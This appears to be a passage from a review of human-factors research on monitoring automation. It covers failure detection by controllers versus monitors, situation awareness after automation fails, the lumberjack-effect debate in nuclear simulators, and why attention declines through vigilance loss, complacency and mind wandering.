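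In the first session, the controllers were faster and more accurate than the monitors, and the gap in the combined score was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The monitors did about as well as those in the first experiment, so the gap grew because the controllers did better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students who alternated between roles had learned to rely on visual cues while monitoring, and kept doing so while controlling, when they should have paid more attention to feel. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing five people in one experiment with six in another.

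After switching to monitoring, the first group did reliably better than people monitoring in their first session. Familiarity with the equipment is unlikely to be the reason, because the third group had spent just as long with it and showed no such improvement. The first group still scored lower than the second group, who were controlling by then. Practice at monitoring helped much less with controlling. The second group had a small advantage on their first day of testing as controllers, but it was gone by the next day, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable.

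According to the 1982 paper, monitors who had controlled the system relied on different perceptual cues from monitors who had not. If the same is true of real equipment, an operator who has only ever supervised it lacks knowledge that they cannot gain through more supervision. However, the students switched roles overnight, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit of controlling lasts.

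### The joystick test

In a 1978 experiment that Gawron reviews, Kessel and Wickens found that people detected failures just as well with a joystick that had no resistance as with one that had 520 grams. They had expected detection to be worse without resistance, which would have suggested that the feel of the stick gives controllers their advantage.

This is good evidence that controllers did not depend on the stick's resistance. It is weaker evidence against proprioception as a whole, because people holding a free-moving stick can still sense their hand's position and speed. They also know what movement they intended, and changing the stick would not affect that knowledge. Controllers may have an advantage because knowing the intended movement lets them predict how the cursor should respond.

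### Pilots on simulated landings

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, studied a more demanding job than the Illinois students' one simple task. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The autopilot flew both the lateral (left and right) and longitudinal (up and down) axes, only one of them, or neither, and the wind ranged from calm to gusts of 30 knots. The failures were slow, subtle deviations from the flight path, whereas the fault in the Illinois study changed how the controls behaved. Pilots detected a failure on a given axis significantly faster when the autopilot was flying that axis. They missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand.

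When Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of the pilot's role from that of workload, they found that role had the dominant influence on detection. They measured workload by how quickly pilots responded to an unrelated signal, and found it lowest when pilots were monitoring and highest when they were flying by hand. (Gawron's review reports the reverse.) Detection times did not rise steadily with workload, as they should have if pilots who were flying failed to notice only because they were too busy.

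Wickens and Kessel suggested that these failures gave the pilots' hands little to feel. In their experiment, a controller had to adopt a new way of moving the stick after a failure. When an aircraft drifts slowly to one side, the pilot only has to steer back a little, using the same kind of movements as before. These corrections hide the drift and take up attention, and they give the pilot hardly any useful information. According to *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) reported that controllers were faster to notice changed dynamics in a simple tracking task, while monitors were faster to notice heading and pitch deviations in a simulator of a large jet.

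An earlier study, *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), recorded 702 landing approaches by 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 707 simulator. It also found that pilots detected faults better when they monitored a full autopilot than when they flew just one axis by hand. The comparison is not quite fair, because pilots flew an axis by hand only after its autopilot had failed. They had already dealt with one problem on the same approach, and they often missed the second.

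The pilots in that simulator were also far more likely to miss an autopilot that had stopped working than one that was slowly pushing the aircraft off course. Experiments that reached opposite conclusions about controlling and monitoring used different kinds of failure, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Vreuls and colleagues point out that the pilots must have realised early on that something would fail on every approach, and were constantly looking for it. The Illinois students faced a failure about every 30 seconds. People in these studies were therefore much more alert than an operator who has watched a reliable system for hours and whose attention may have declined.

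### When controlling helps

W. B. Rouse proposed a reconciliation in 1981, in which controlling helps a person detect failures if it provides cues that bear directly on the failure and the person's workload is low enough to use them. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from looking for failures. Sheridan had suggested a similar rule in 1976. That same year, Curry and Ephrath, quoted in *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems*, predicted that monitors would detect failures faster than controllers if steering took a lot of attention or if controllers adapted slowly.

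Rouse's proposal fits the Illinois experiments and the landing studies, as Gawron notes, but Rouse already knew many of the results it had to explain. Compared with the Illinois task, the landings also gave the controller fewer useful cues and demanded more attention, so they can't show which of Rouse's two conditions made the difference.

The Illinois experiments tested the second condition by giving people an extra task in some trials, which was to keep an unstable marker centred on the screen with their left hand. If controlling helps only when people have attention to spare, this should have reduced the controllers' advantage. In a preliminary version with three subjects, Wickens and Kessel found the advantage grew. With five subjects it stayed about the same, and with eighteen the extra task harmed controllers more than monitors, though the controllers remained ahead. The samples are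 too small to draw firm conclusions from the differences, but the results give little support to a simple rule about workload.

The kind of extra work seems to matter more than the amount. In a 1980 experiment that Gawron also reviews, Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, while a second tracking task did not. For controllers, the second tracking task was the harmful one. Micalizzi and Wickens (1980), in *The Application of Additive Factors Methodology to Workload Assessment*, tested this idea by having people monitor an autopilot while doing a separate reaction-time task. Making the stimulus harder to see slowed reactions more when people were also monitoring, but making the response more complicated slowed them by the same amount either way. Monitoring therefore competes with other work that requires perception, but much less with work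 that mainly requires movement. A pilot who hands over the flying is freer to do manual tasks, but may not have much more attention for reading other instruments.

Van den Eijkel and colleagues provide a more recent test of Rouse's first condition. They had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light twin-engined aircraft and introduced two gradual problems. In one, the left engine lost power over a minute. In the other, ice built up and made the nose rise. Each pilot met each problem once while flying by hand and once while using the autopilot. A pilot flying by hand could feel both problems, because the aircraft kept departing from its path and needed correcting. The engine failure also showed on a gauge, but no instrument pointed directly to the ice.

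Pilots took about as long to notice the engine failure when flying by hand (20.8 seconds on average) as on autopilot (20.4 seconds). On autopilot, 13 of the 20 noticed it first from the engine's pressure gauge. When flying by hand, only 7 did, and the other 13 noticed the aircraft rolling and yawing. They noticed the ice after 69.8 seconds by hand and 77.7 seconds on autopilot, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Controlling gave the pilots useful cues in both cases, but it made them faster, if at all, only when monitoring offered no equally good cue. Rouse's first condition is therefore incomplete. The results are also hard to reconcile with the suggestion in Gawron's summary that controlling helps in simple tasks and monitoring helps in complex ones like flying an aircraft.

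The icing flights also show that people can miss a fault because they are correcting for it unknowingly. Two pilots flying by hand noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, apparently because they had been pushing the nose down or adjusting the trim (which holds a steady control input for the pilot) without realising it. Eight pilots using the autopilot also noticed only at the stall, even though the control column moved with the autopilot's inputs and was by then fully forward. The other 12 pilots using the autopilot noticed the column moving.

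People monitoring automation can therefore use feel too, provided the controls move and they keep hold of them. Of the 13 pilots who had their hands on the column while the autopilot was flying through the ice, two failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the seven whose hands were off it. Those with their hands on the column detected the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so part of this difference may be because more careful pilots kept them on the column. In many newer aircraft, the controls do not move with the autopilot, so pilots cannot get this cue.

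Some of the pilots flying by hand also tested the aircraft. They kept having to trim the nose down and suspected a problem, so they stopped trimming, took the pressure off the column and watched what the aircraft did. A pilot using the autopilot has to disconnect it to make the same test, and if it has been compensating for a serious fault, the aircraft may immediately become hard to control.

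## Understanding the situation and taking over after automation fails

Detecting a failure is only the first step of an intervention. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied the later steps by measuring how long people took to make a decision after the computer helping them failed. They wanted to know whether people recover slowly because they understand the situation less well.

### A navigation aid that failed

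Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

| Level of control | Who made the decision |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without advice |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing the system's recommendation |
| Consensual | The system, but it acted only if the person agreed |
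| Monitored | The system, and it acted unless the person vetoed the choice |
| Full automation | The system, with no say for the person |

When the expert system failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide than people who had been making the decisions themselves. The delay was longest after full automation, which also produced the lowest situation awareness. People who had worked at intermediate levels of automation had shorter delays and lost less situation awareness.

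The loss of awareness was at Level 2, comprehension. Participants using the automation could report the basic facts of the situation about as well as those working manually, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. Similarly, someone following a satnav may be able to name the road they are on but not explain why the route uses it.

Endsley and Kiris used this difference to decide between the possible causes. Missing information was unlikely, because the display still showed the facts needed for the decision. If people had been complacent or inattentive, they should have known fewer of those facts. That left passive processing, in which people read the information but did not work with it as they would have if they had been making the decision themselves.

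This argument by elimination doesn't fully rule out complacency. A person who trusts the expert system might read every figure on the display without asking whether the recommendation makes sense. They would know the facts without understanding the situation, as these participants did. The experiment's design can't distinguish people who fail to understand because they aren't making the decisions from people who could understand but see no reason to try. A warning that the system makes mistakes might help the second group but do little for the first.

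The link between awareness and decision time may also partly reflect the need to switch tasks. People in the manual condition had been making navigation decisions right up to the failure, while the others had to start making them. That switch could slow even a person who understood the situation perfectly. Since the level of control affected both awareness and practice at deciding, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the delay.

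People remember words better if they have had to come up with them than if they have only read them. This finding, called the generation effect, is independent evidence that producing an answer has benefits that reading one lacks. Slides from a lecture published by NASA use it to explain why people understand a situation poorly after automation fails, and treat it as separate from complacency and lost skill. But remembering a word is very different from understanding a traffic situation, so the effect makes it plausible that passive processing contributes to poor understanding without showing how much.

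Kerstholt and Passenier (2000), in *Fault management in supervisory control*, studied how maritime trainees dealt with faults in a ship's systems. In their first experiment, 39 trainees diagnosed several disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often trainees checked each subsystem and made them slower to solve the problems. Trainees also tended to finish with one disturbance before looking at the next, which is a poor strategy when one fault is causing another.

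In the second experiment, some trainees received a diagnosis from a fully automatic aid, and others reached one by working through an interactive aid. Trainees took more wrong actions with the automatic aid. This is better evidence for passive processing than the navigation study, because both groups got the same advice but differed in how they reached it. However, working through the interactive aid may have led trainees to look at readings that the others never checked. The effects of active reasoning and extra information are hard to separate, because reasoning about a fault usually involves looking for more evidence.

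### Which automated functions hurt recovery

The navigation study automated one decision to different degrees. Endsley and Kaber tested whether it matters which part of a task the computer takes over, using all ten levels of their scale on a fast-moving screen task. Coloured boxes of various sizes moved at different speeds towards a deadline in the middle of the display, and operators had to select and eliminate them before they reached it. Operators received a reward for each box they eliminated and a penalty for each one that reached the deadline. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so operators needed a strategy.

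Kaber and Endsley describe an experiment in which thirty students each did four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to do everything by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the display three times and asked SAGAT questions.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, students completed the most tasks while the automation worked if they made the plans and the computer carried them out, either alone or with the student. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than leaving that job to either one. After the automation failed, students recovered worse if the computer had been carrying out the actions, so automating this function helped most in normal operation but did the most harm after a failure.

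The awareness results do not fit the passive-processing explanation well. Students had higher awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option, whereas automating the choice had lowered awareness in the navigation study. The most likely reason for the difference is time pressure. Choosing between moving boxes takes attention that a student could otherwise use to track them. A navigation decision allows time to think, and a person comes to understand it by thinking about it. If so, automating a decision can raise awareness when the operator has too little attention to spare, but lower it when making the decision is what prompts the operator to think.

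Lost awareness also doesn't obviously explain the poor recoveries. Handing over the actions made recovery worse, and in this task the actions were quick, repetitive movements whose rhythm a person could easily lose. Endsley and Kaber measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so they could not check whether the students who knew least when the automation failed also recovered worst. The samples were also small, since thirty students doing two trials of each kind gives 60 trials of each kind across ten levels, or an average of six per level.

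In 2004 Kaber and Endsley published an experiment that added a second task, monitoring a gauge, and alternated the main task between manual and automated control. Low levels of automation again gave the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave people higher situation awareness, but they did not perform better or report a lower workload. People monitored the gauge better when the main task was automated for longer.

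Endsley has since pointed to two other experiments, from 2009 and 2017, in which people with better awareness took over from failed automation faster. The theory predicts these correlations, but they would also appear if some participants were more capable or attentive than others and so did better on both measures.

### The lumberjack effect

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see whether results like these formed a pattern. They ranked the versions of each system by degree of automation, which is higher when the machine does more of each stage of a task or takes on later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance and, less strongly, lower workload while the automation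 worked, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The drawbacks were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing actions.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the pattern would hold for professionals doing their own jobs. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had included anyone but students. One of the four had given military personnel a task outside their expertise. None of the four showed a statistically reliable loss of awareness or decline in performance after a failure.

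That is weaker evidence against the effect than it sounds, because the meta-analysis ranked two versions of a system differently only when the difference between them was statistically significant. A study too small to reach significance scored zero even if its results were in the predicted direction. Endsley noted that three of the four studies did find differences in that direction. The *p*-values, which give the chance of a difference at least that large if automation had no effect, were 0.16 in a study with six participants, 0.07 in one with three participants per condition, and 0.14 in one with 20 air traffic controllers. These results neither establish nor rule out the effect among professionals.

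Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) offered a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They analysed a 2002 experiment in which eight crews of three licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, a replica that models a whole nuclear plant. The crews followed written procedures using a computerised system with four degrees of automation, starting with manual execution, and each crew worked at all four.

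Every scenario involved a stuck valve:

1. For about half an hour, the crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure. This meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves, which control the larger relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open, and the procedure system could not go on to the next step. The crew could stop the leak by closing a separate block valve.
2. A second fault, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into action again. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
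3. The reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system once more.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides covering four Norwegian-led studies, reports that more automation did not reliably change how quickly crews responded, how well they performed or how heavy their workload was. Situation awareness rose steadily with the degree of automation (*p* = 0.01 for the trend), although it was predicted to fall. As automation increased, however, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and worse cooperation with the automation.

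Two of the other studies in the slides also failed to find the expected harms of automation, but neither is a strong test. In an experiment on a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no reliable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The published statistics fit a sample of only six people, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with its failures. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track of what was happening, examined the 17 probable cases they found, and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The study had no manual condition, so it could not show whether crews would have lost track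 less often when running the plant themselves.

### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives bad advice, such as telling the crew to take the wrong step. In the experiment, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working, and an aid that helps crews manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve.

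Endsley sided with Jamieson and Skraaning because, she argued, many real automation failures look like this one. Jamieson and Skraaning developed the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. The stuck valve counts as an automation failure in the sense used here, because the procedure system could not handle the situation and the crew had to step in. Wickens and colleagues are still right that the result does not apply to crews who receive wrong instructions. The study of maritime trainees has the same limit, since the faults were in the ship and the aids gave sound advice, but it did find a harmful effect.

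The measure of awareness is the weakest part of the nuclear experiment. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. A well-trained operator could answer many of the questions from general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that operators might have understood the situation only towards the end, and ratings made afterwards would then hide their earlier confusion.

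Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the valve caused trouble throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep thinking about it and were not recalling an isolated event. They had also wanted to avoid interrupting the crews. Their questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking measure that had correlated moderately with a freeze-and-question test in two earlier studies (about 0.5 in absolute value). But that evidence supports the eye-tracking measure, and the questionnaire borrowed only its focus on important parameters. The rise in scores probably means that operators using more automation agreed better with the experts about what was important, but it is poor evidence that they knew more about the state of the plant when the valve stuck.

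Endsley also doubted the rise itself, because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. Skraaning and Jamieson were right to reject this argument, because when the same people work in every condition, the proper comparison is between each person's own scores. If every operator scored five points higher with automation, but the best operator scored 30 points more than the worst, the intervals for the two conditions would overlap heavily even though everyone benefited equally.

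Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on response time, but eight crews, each supplying one result per condition, might be too few to reveal one. They did find effects on the ratings, which seem to have come from individual operators and so would give three times as many data points. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they replied with a larger analysis that added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. The differences were again far from significant (*p* = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). They calculated that this analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (its statistical power).

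This makes a long delay unlikely in these scenarios. How short a delay it rules out depends on the size assumed in the analysis, and a delay too short to detect could still matter if the plant is losing coolant. A range for the difference in seconds would be more useful to a designer than a *p*-value because it would show the longest delay consistent with the data.

Repeating the fault may also have hidden a harmful effect of automation. Crews faced a stuck relief valve in all four conditions, and Endsley argued that after the first one it could hardly have surprised them. Skraaning and Jamieson pointed out that many crews still failed to find the block-valve solution, or found it late, so the crews had not simply learned the answer. Randomising the order of the conditions also kept practice from consistently favouring one of them, but it didn't remove the variation that practice adds. With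 eight crews, that variation could easily obscure a modest difference. A crew that has seen one stuck valve is also expecting trouble, like the participants in the detection experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how crews would handle the first failure after months of reliable operation.

The two sides also disagree about the operators' complaints. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the only results that directly addressed the out-of-the-loop problem, and that those results supported the lumberjack effect. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that operators may have disliked the automation because it was new to them, or because they guessed what the experimenters expected. Both could be right. When experienced operators say they are losing track, designers have good reason to investigate, but the operators' ratings don't show that they would respond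 more slowly, and in this experiment they were not measurably slower.

Finally, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off. That is true, but automation's effect on routine performance is the less controversial half. Testing the other half, the prediction that more automation makes failures harder to handle, does not require that measure.

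### Whether "more automation" is one thing

Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that degrees of automation may be impossible to rank in a real workplace. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six simulator scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the sorting by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices were active, they could produce almost any order by changing what they measured. Several airlines also defined levels of automation for their pilots, then abandoned them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from low to high.

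This is a good reason not to apply the lumberjack effect to a whole cockpit or control room. It is a weaker objection to the experiments, including the one with the stuck valve, which varied the automation of a single aid and could rank its versions from least to most automated.

The dispute now centers on what the lumberjack effect predicts. Skraaning and Jamieson read it as a universal claim, so they count a well-run experiment that finds no effect as evidence against it. Endsley takes it to mean that more automation makes trouble after a failure more likely, by an amount that depends on the task. In Endsley's view, the risk is greater in continuous control, when people queue up actions in advance, and when other tasks compete for attention. Endsley considers it comparatively safe to work through a checklist with nothing else to do, and thinks the attention that automation frees could raise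 awareness. Skraaning and Jamieson called this description of the crews' work "grossly incorrect", since the operators had been handling several developing problems at once.

Endsley's version is more believable because the results vary so much, but it is harder to refute if both a rise and a fall in awareness are consistent with it. It would be easier to test if its supporters predicted which tasks should produce which result. Endsley's account of competing tasks comes close to such a prediction. If that account is correct, giving the same crews an unrelated job alongside the procedure should shrink or reverse the rise in awareness. Measuring awareness during the scenario could test this.

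## Why attention to automated systems declines

The nuclear crews were busy throughout their scenarios and expected trouble, so little can be learned from their results about operators whose attention has drifted from a machine that seems to be working. At least four different processes can make a person late to notice a failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others, though researchers often attribute such lapses simply to poor vigilance. Mosier and colleagues found a probable vigilance failure in 77% of the reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System where they suspected over-reliance on automation, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

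| Process | What triggers it | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long, unbroken watch for rare signals | Noticing the failure |
| Complacency | Trust in reliable automation, usually while other tasks compete for attention | Noticing it, and identifying it if the person accepts the machine's diagnosis unchecked |
| Mind wandering | Spare attention while all seems well | Noticing it, and identifying it if the person missed what led up to it |
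| Masked feedback | Automation that corrects a fault or removes a cue to it | Noticing and identifying it, even for someone paying full attention |

### The vigilance decrement

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how well a person detects signals as they keep watch for longer. In the standard laboratory task, a participant watches a display for an occasional signal. Most of the decline occurs within the first 15 minutes, and sometimes sooner.

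Psychologists disagree about why attention declines. The older view is that monitoring gives people too little to do, so their arousal drops. Young and Stanton (2002), in *Attention and automation*, proposed a variant in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a light workload. Others point out that participants rate these dull tasks as hard and stressful, and conclude that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. The two views lead to different advice, since extra work should help people who are underloaded but harm those who are exhausted. Gawron notes that stimulants, loud noise and the threat of an electric shock improved detection in vigilance experiments, which favours the older view. Stronger, longer and more frequent signals also helped, but either view could explain that.

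*The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), a commentary, argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans even in theory. For design purposes, it is enough that ordinary people's attention lapses within a normal watch.

The vigilance decrement is less certain in working operators, because they seldom do nothing but watch. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator as the "pilot monitoring", the crew member who watches while the other one flies. Part of that job is to call out altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends towards them. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made them all. But they did no worse on the third callout of a flight segment than on the first.

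At 22% of the moments when the experimenters checked, the monitoring pilot was talking to someone or operating equipment. These other duties may have prevented a decrement by interrupting the watch, but they also led to misses. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were only monitoring and 42% when they were also doing something else. The segments lasted 16.5 minutes on average, long enough for a decrement to appear in a laboratory but much shorter than the cruise on a long flight. The experiment therefore establishes that experienced monitors miss a good deal even without a decrement, but it can't rule out a decline over several hours.

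### Complacency

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and colleagues studied complacency with a simplified flight task. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand. They also had to either find engine malfunctions themselves or supervise automation that did so. According to Gawron, participants detected 70% of malfunctions manually but less than 40% when monitoring the automation. Pilots also did poorly, detecting less than 60%. In another experiment, people caught fewer automation failures when the automation was more reliable.

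Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability varied during the session. After about 20 minutes, people using the constant-reliability automation were substantially worse at detecting its failures. They had probably formed an expectation of its reliability early on and stopped revising it, while people using the variable-reliability automation had a reason to keep checking.

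The most informative result of the series is that participants who had nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. If boredom or fatigue had caused the misses that occurred when participants had other tasks, monitoring alone should have been the worst condition. The failures must also have been visible, since people saw them when they looked. The remaining explanation is how people divide their attention between tasks. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

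However, a detection rate does not measure how much checking was warranted, given the automation's reliability and the stakes. The automation dealt with some malfunctions, so participants who supervised it had fewer left to find. Giving more attention to the tracking and fuel tasks could have been sensible.

### How often should the operator have looked?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure is not proof of complacency unless the researcher knows how often the person should have looked. Someone with several tasks cannot watch one display all the time, so even the best schedule for checking it will leave some failures undiscovered for a while. They also disliked the blame implied by the word "complacency", writing that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy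 Aerossurance).

A simple calculation illustrates the point. An operator is busy with other work and looks up at an automated system every *T* minutes. Each look costs *s* in lost work, failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and every minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs *c*. Looking therefore costs *s*/*T* per minute. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it waits *T*/2 minutes on average, and delay costs λ*cT*/2 per minute. The total is

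*s*/*T* + λ*cT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −*s*/*T*² + λ*c*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*s*/(λ*c*))

With *s* = 1 and *c* = 2, a look costs as much as half a minute of delay, and the results for two failure rates are:

| | λ = 0.01 (one failure per 100 minutes) | λ = 0.0001 (one per 10,000 minutes, about a week) |
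|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average delay in noticing a failure | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Cost of looking, per minute | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cost of delay, per minute | 0.1 | 0.01 |

When failures are a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks is ten times longer, and so is the average delay in noticing a failure. An investigator who knew only that the operator of the system with rarer failures took 50 minutes to notice one might well call that operator complacent, even though no other schedule of checks would have been better.

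If the operator of the first system wrongly believes that its failures are as rare as the second's, that operator will also look every 100 minutes. The cost is then 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 per minute, about five times the minimum of 0.2. This operator is complacent and the second system's operator is not, even though both look equally often, because the first system fails more often.

The formula assumes that failures occur independently at a steady rate, that no alarm signals them, and that each one persists until the next look, which always reveals it. It also assumes that every look takes the same effort and that the harm from a failure grows evenly with time. The last assumption is often false in dangerous work, where there may be a deadline for preventing damage that the formula does not include. If a plant's operator has to act within 20 minutes of a failure but looks only every 100 minutes,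 they will find four out of five failures too late.

The calculation also suggests why people who only had to monitor did so well. They had no other work to neglect, so they lost very little by looking. If *s* falls from 1 to 0.01, the best interval between looks for the more reliable system drops from 100 minutes back to 10.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* modeled the multi-task simulation itself and found that, contrary to the simple formula, the best looking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than other participants, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less so. The disagreement with the simple formula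 shows that we can't determine how often people should have looked until someone specifies the penalties, which an experimenter can set with a scoring system but people would argue about in a cockpit.

Eye tracking measures how often people look at information, so it provides better evidence of reduced checking than a missed failure does. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often when they used automation than when they worked manually. These findings still can't establish that the operators checked too little.

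Accident investigators rarely have either figure. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents it reviewed from 2005 on, Aerossurance reports. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, has proposed asking instead what risk people perceived and what risk they were willing to accept. In the calculation, perceived risk corresponds to the operator's own estimates of λ and *c*, and accepted risk to the weight the operator gives to delay. These questions are more useful than the label because they distinguish a mistaken estimate of the failure rate, which calls for better information, from a willingness to accept too much risk, which calls for a different remedy.

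### Mind wandering

A complacent operator may be working hard on another task, while an operator whose mind is wandering is thinking about something unrelated to any of their tasks. The operator whose mind is wandering may look at the right gauge at the right time without taking in the reading.

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York and asked them every two minutes whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something else, such as dinner. The pilots could let the flight computer manage the descent, or use a lower level of automation and plan the descent themselves, selecting each altitude and speed.

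| When the experimenter asked | Immediate task | Wider flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the automation | 24% | 52% | 25% |

Pilots thought further ahead when they used more automation, as its designers had hoped. Their minds wandered about as much at either level of automation, and more when the flight was going well. The comparison between levels is weak because pilots chose the level themselves and used the lower one at only 24 of the 144 prompts. The figure for pilots who were missing a target is based on only two unrelated thoughts out of 28. Still, it makes sense that people concentrate when they are in difficulty, and that trouble-free automation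 gives them fewer occasions to concentrate.

The 2015 experiment examined the effect of the pilot's role separately from that of the automation. Participants were the pilot flying in some segments and the pilot monitoring in others. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were in effect watching the same system, and they spent similar amounts of time on other duties. Even so, participants reported unrelated thoughts at 21% of prompts as the pilot flying and 41% as the pilot monitoring. Responsibility for the flight seems, by itself, to hold a person's attention. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 34 of 102 prompts, or 33%, for what appears to be the same monitoring condition. Monitoring pilots' minds wandered at a similar rate whether their colleague was using the automation or flying by hand.

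Casner and Schooler found that pilots were at least as likely to report unrelated thoughts at the start of a segment as later on, so tiredness from a long watch is an unlikely cause. They suggest that novices in a laboratory take time to learn how rarely anything happens, whereas experienced pilots already know and can start daydreaming right away.

The harm done by the daydreaming is harder to judge. During arrivals, when callouts came one after another, pilots had made 91% of the callouts preceding on-task reports and 68% of those preceding off-task reports. The pattern reversed during approaches, which had more gaps between callouts, with 70% made before on-task reports and 92% before off-task ones. Casner and Schooler think that pilots fitted their daydreams into the gaps. If so, they did it imperfectly, since their minds still wandered at about 30% of prompts when a callout was pending,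 compared with 43% during gaps. The timing of the reports also makes it hard to tell whether daydreaming caused the misses. Pilots' reports before a callout didn't predict whether they would make it, and a thought reported up to two minutes after a missed callout may not have been present when they missed it.

Gouraud and colleagues propose that complacency and mind wandering reinforce each other through working memory. An operator who trusts the automation devotes less working memory to it, and unrelated thoughts take up the rest. When the automation fails, the operator has too little working memory left to work out what has happened. They acknowledge that mind wandering may instead cause complacency. They also draw on reading research, in which people whose minds wander understand the text less well. A reader who misses a few sentences understands less of the story, finds it less absorbing,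 and their mind wanders again. An operator who missed the first signs of a problem could likewise have trouble identifying it, even after an alarm has brought their attention back.

If trust in automation lets people's minds wander, their minds should wander more when the system is more reliable. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot as it avoided obstacles, for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. Mind wandering did not depend on reliability. A sample of 16 could easily miss a small effect, and the result counts against the proposal only if participants trusted the more reliable autopilot more. Still, the evidence so far better fits the view that complacency and mind wandering are separate problems that often occur together.

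Mind wandering and a loss of vigilance may also be distinguishable by eye movements. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) describes a different pattern for each during a supervisory task.

### Masked feedback

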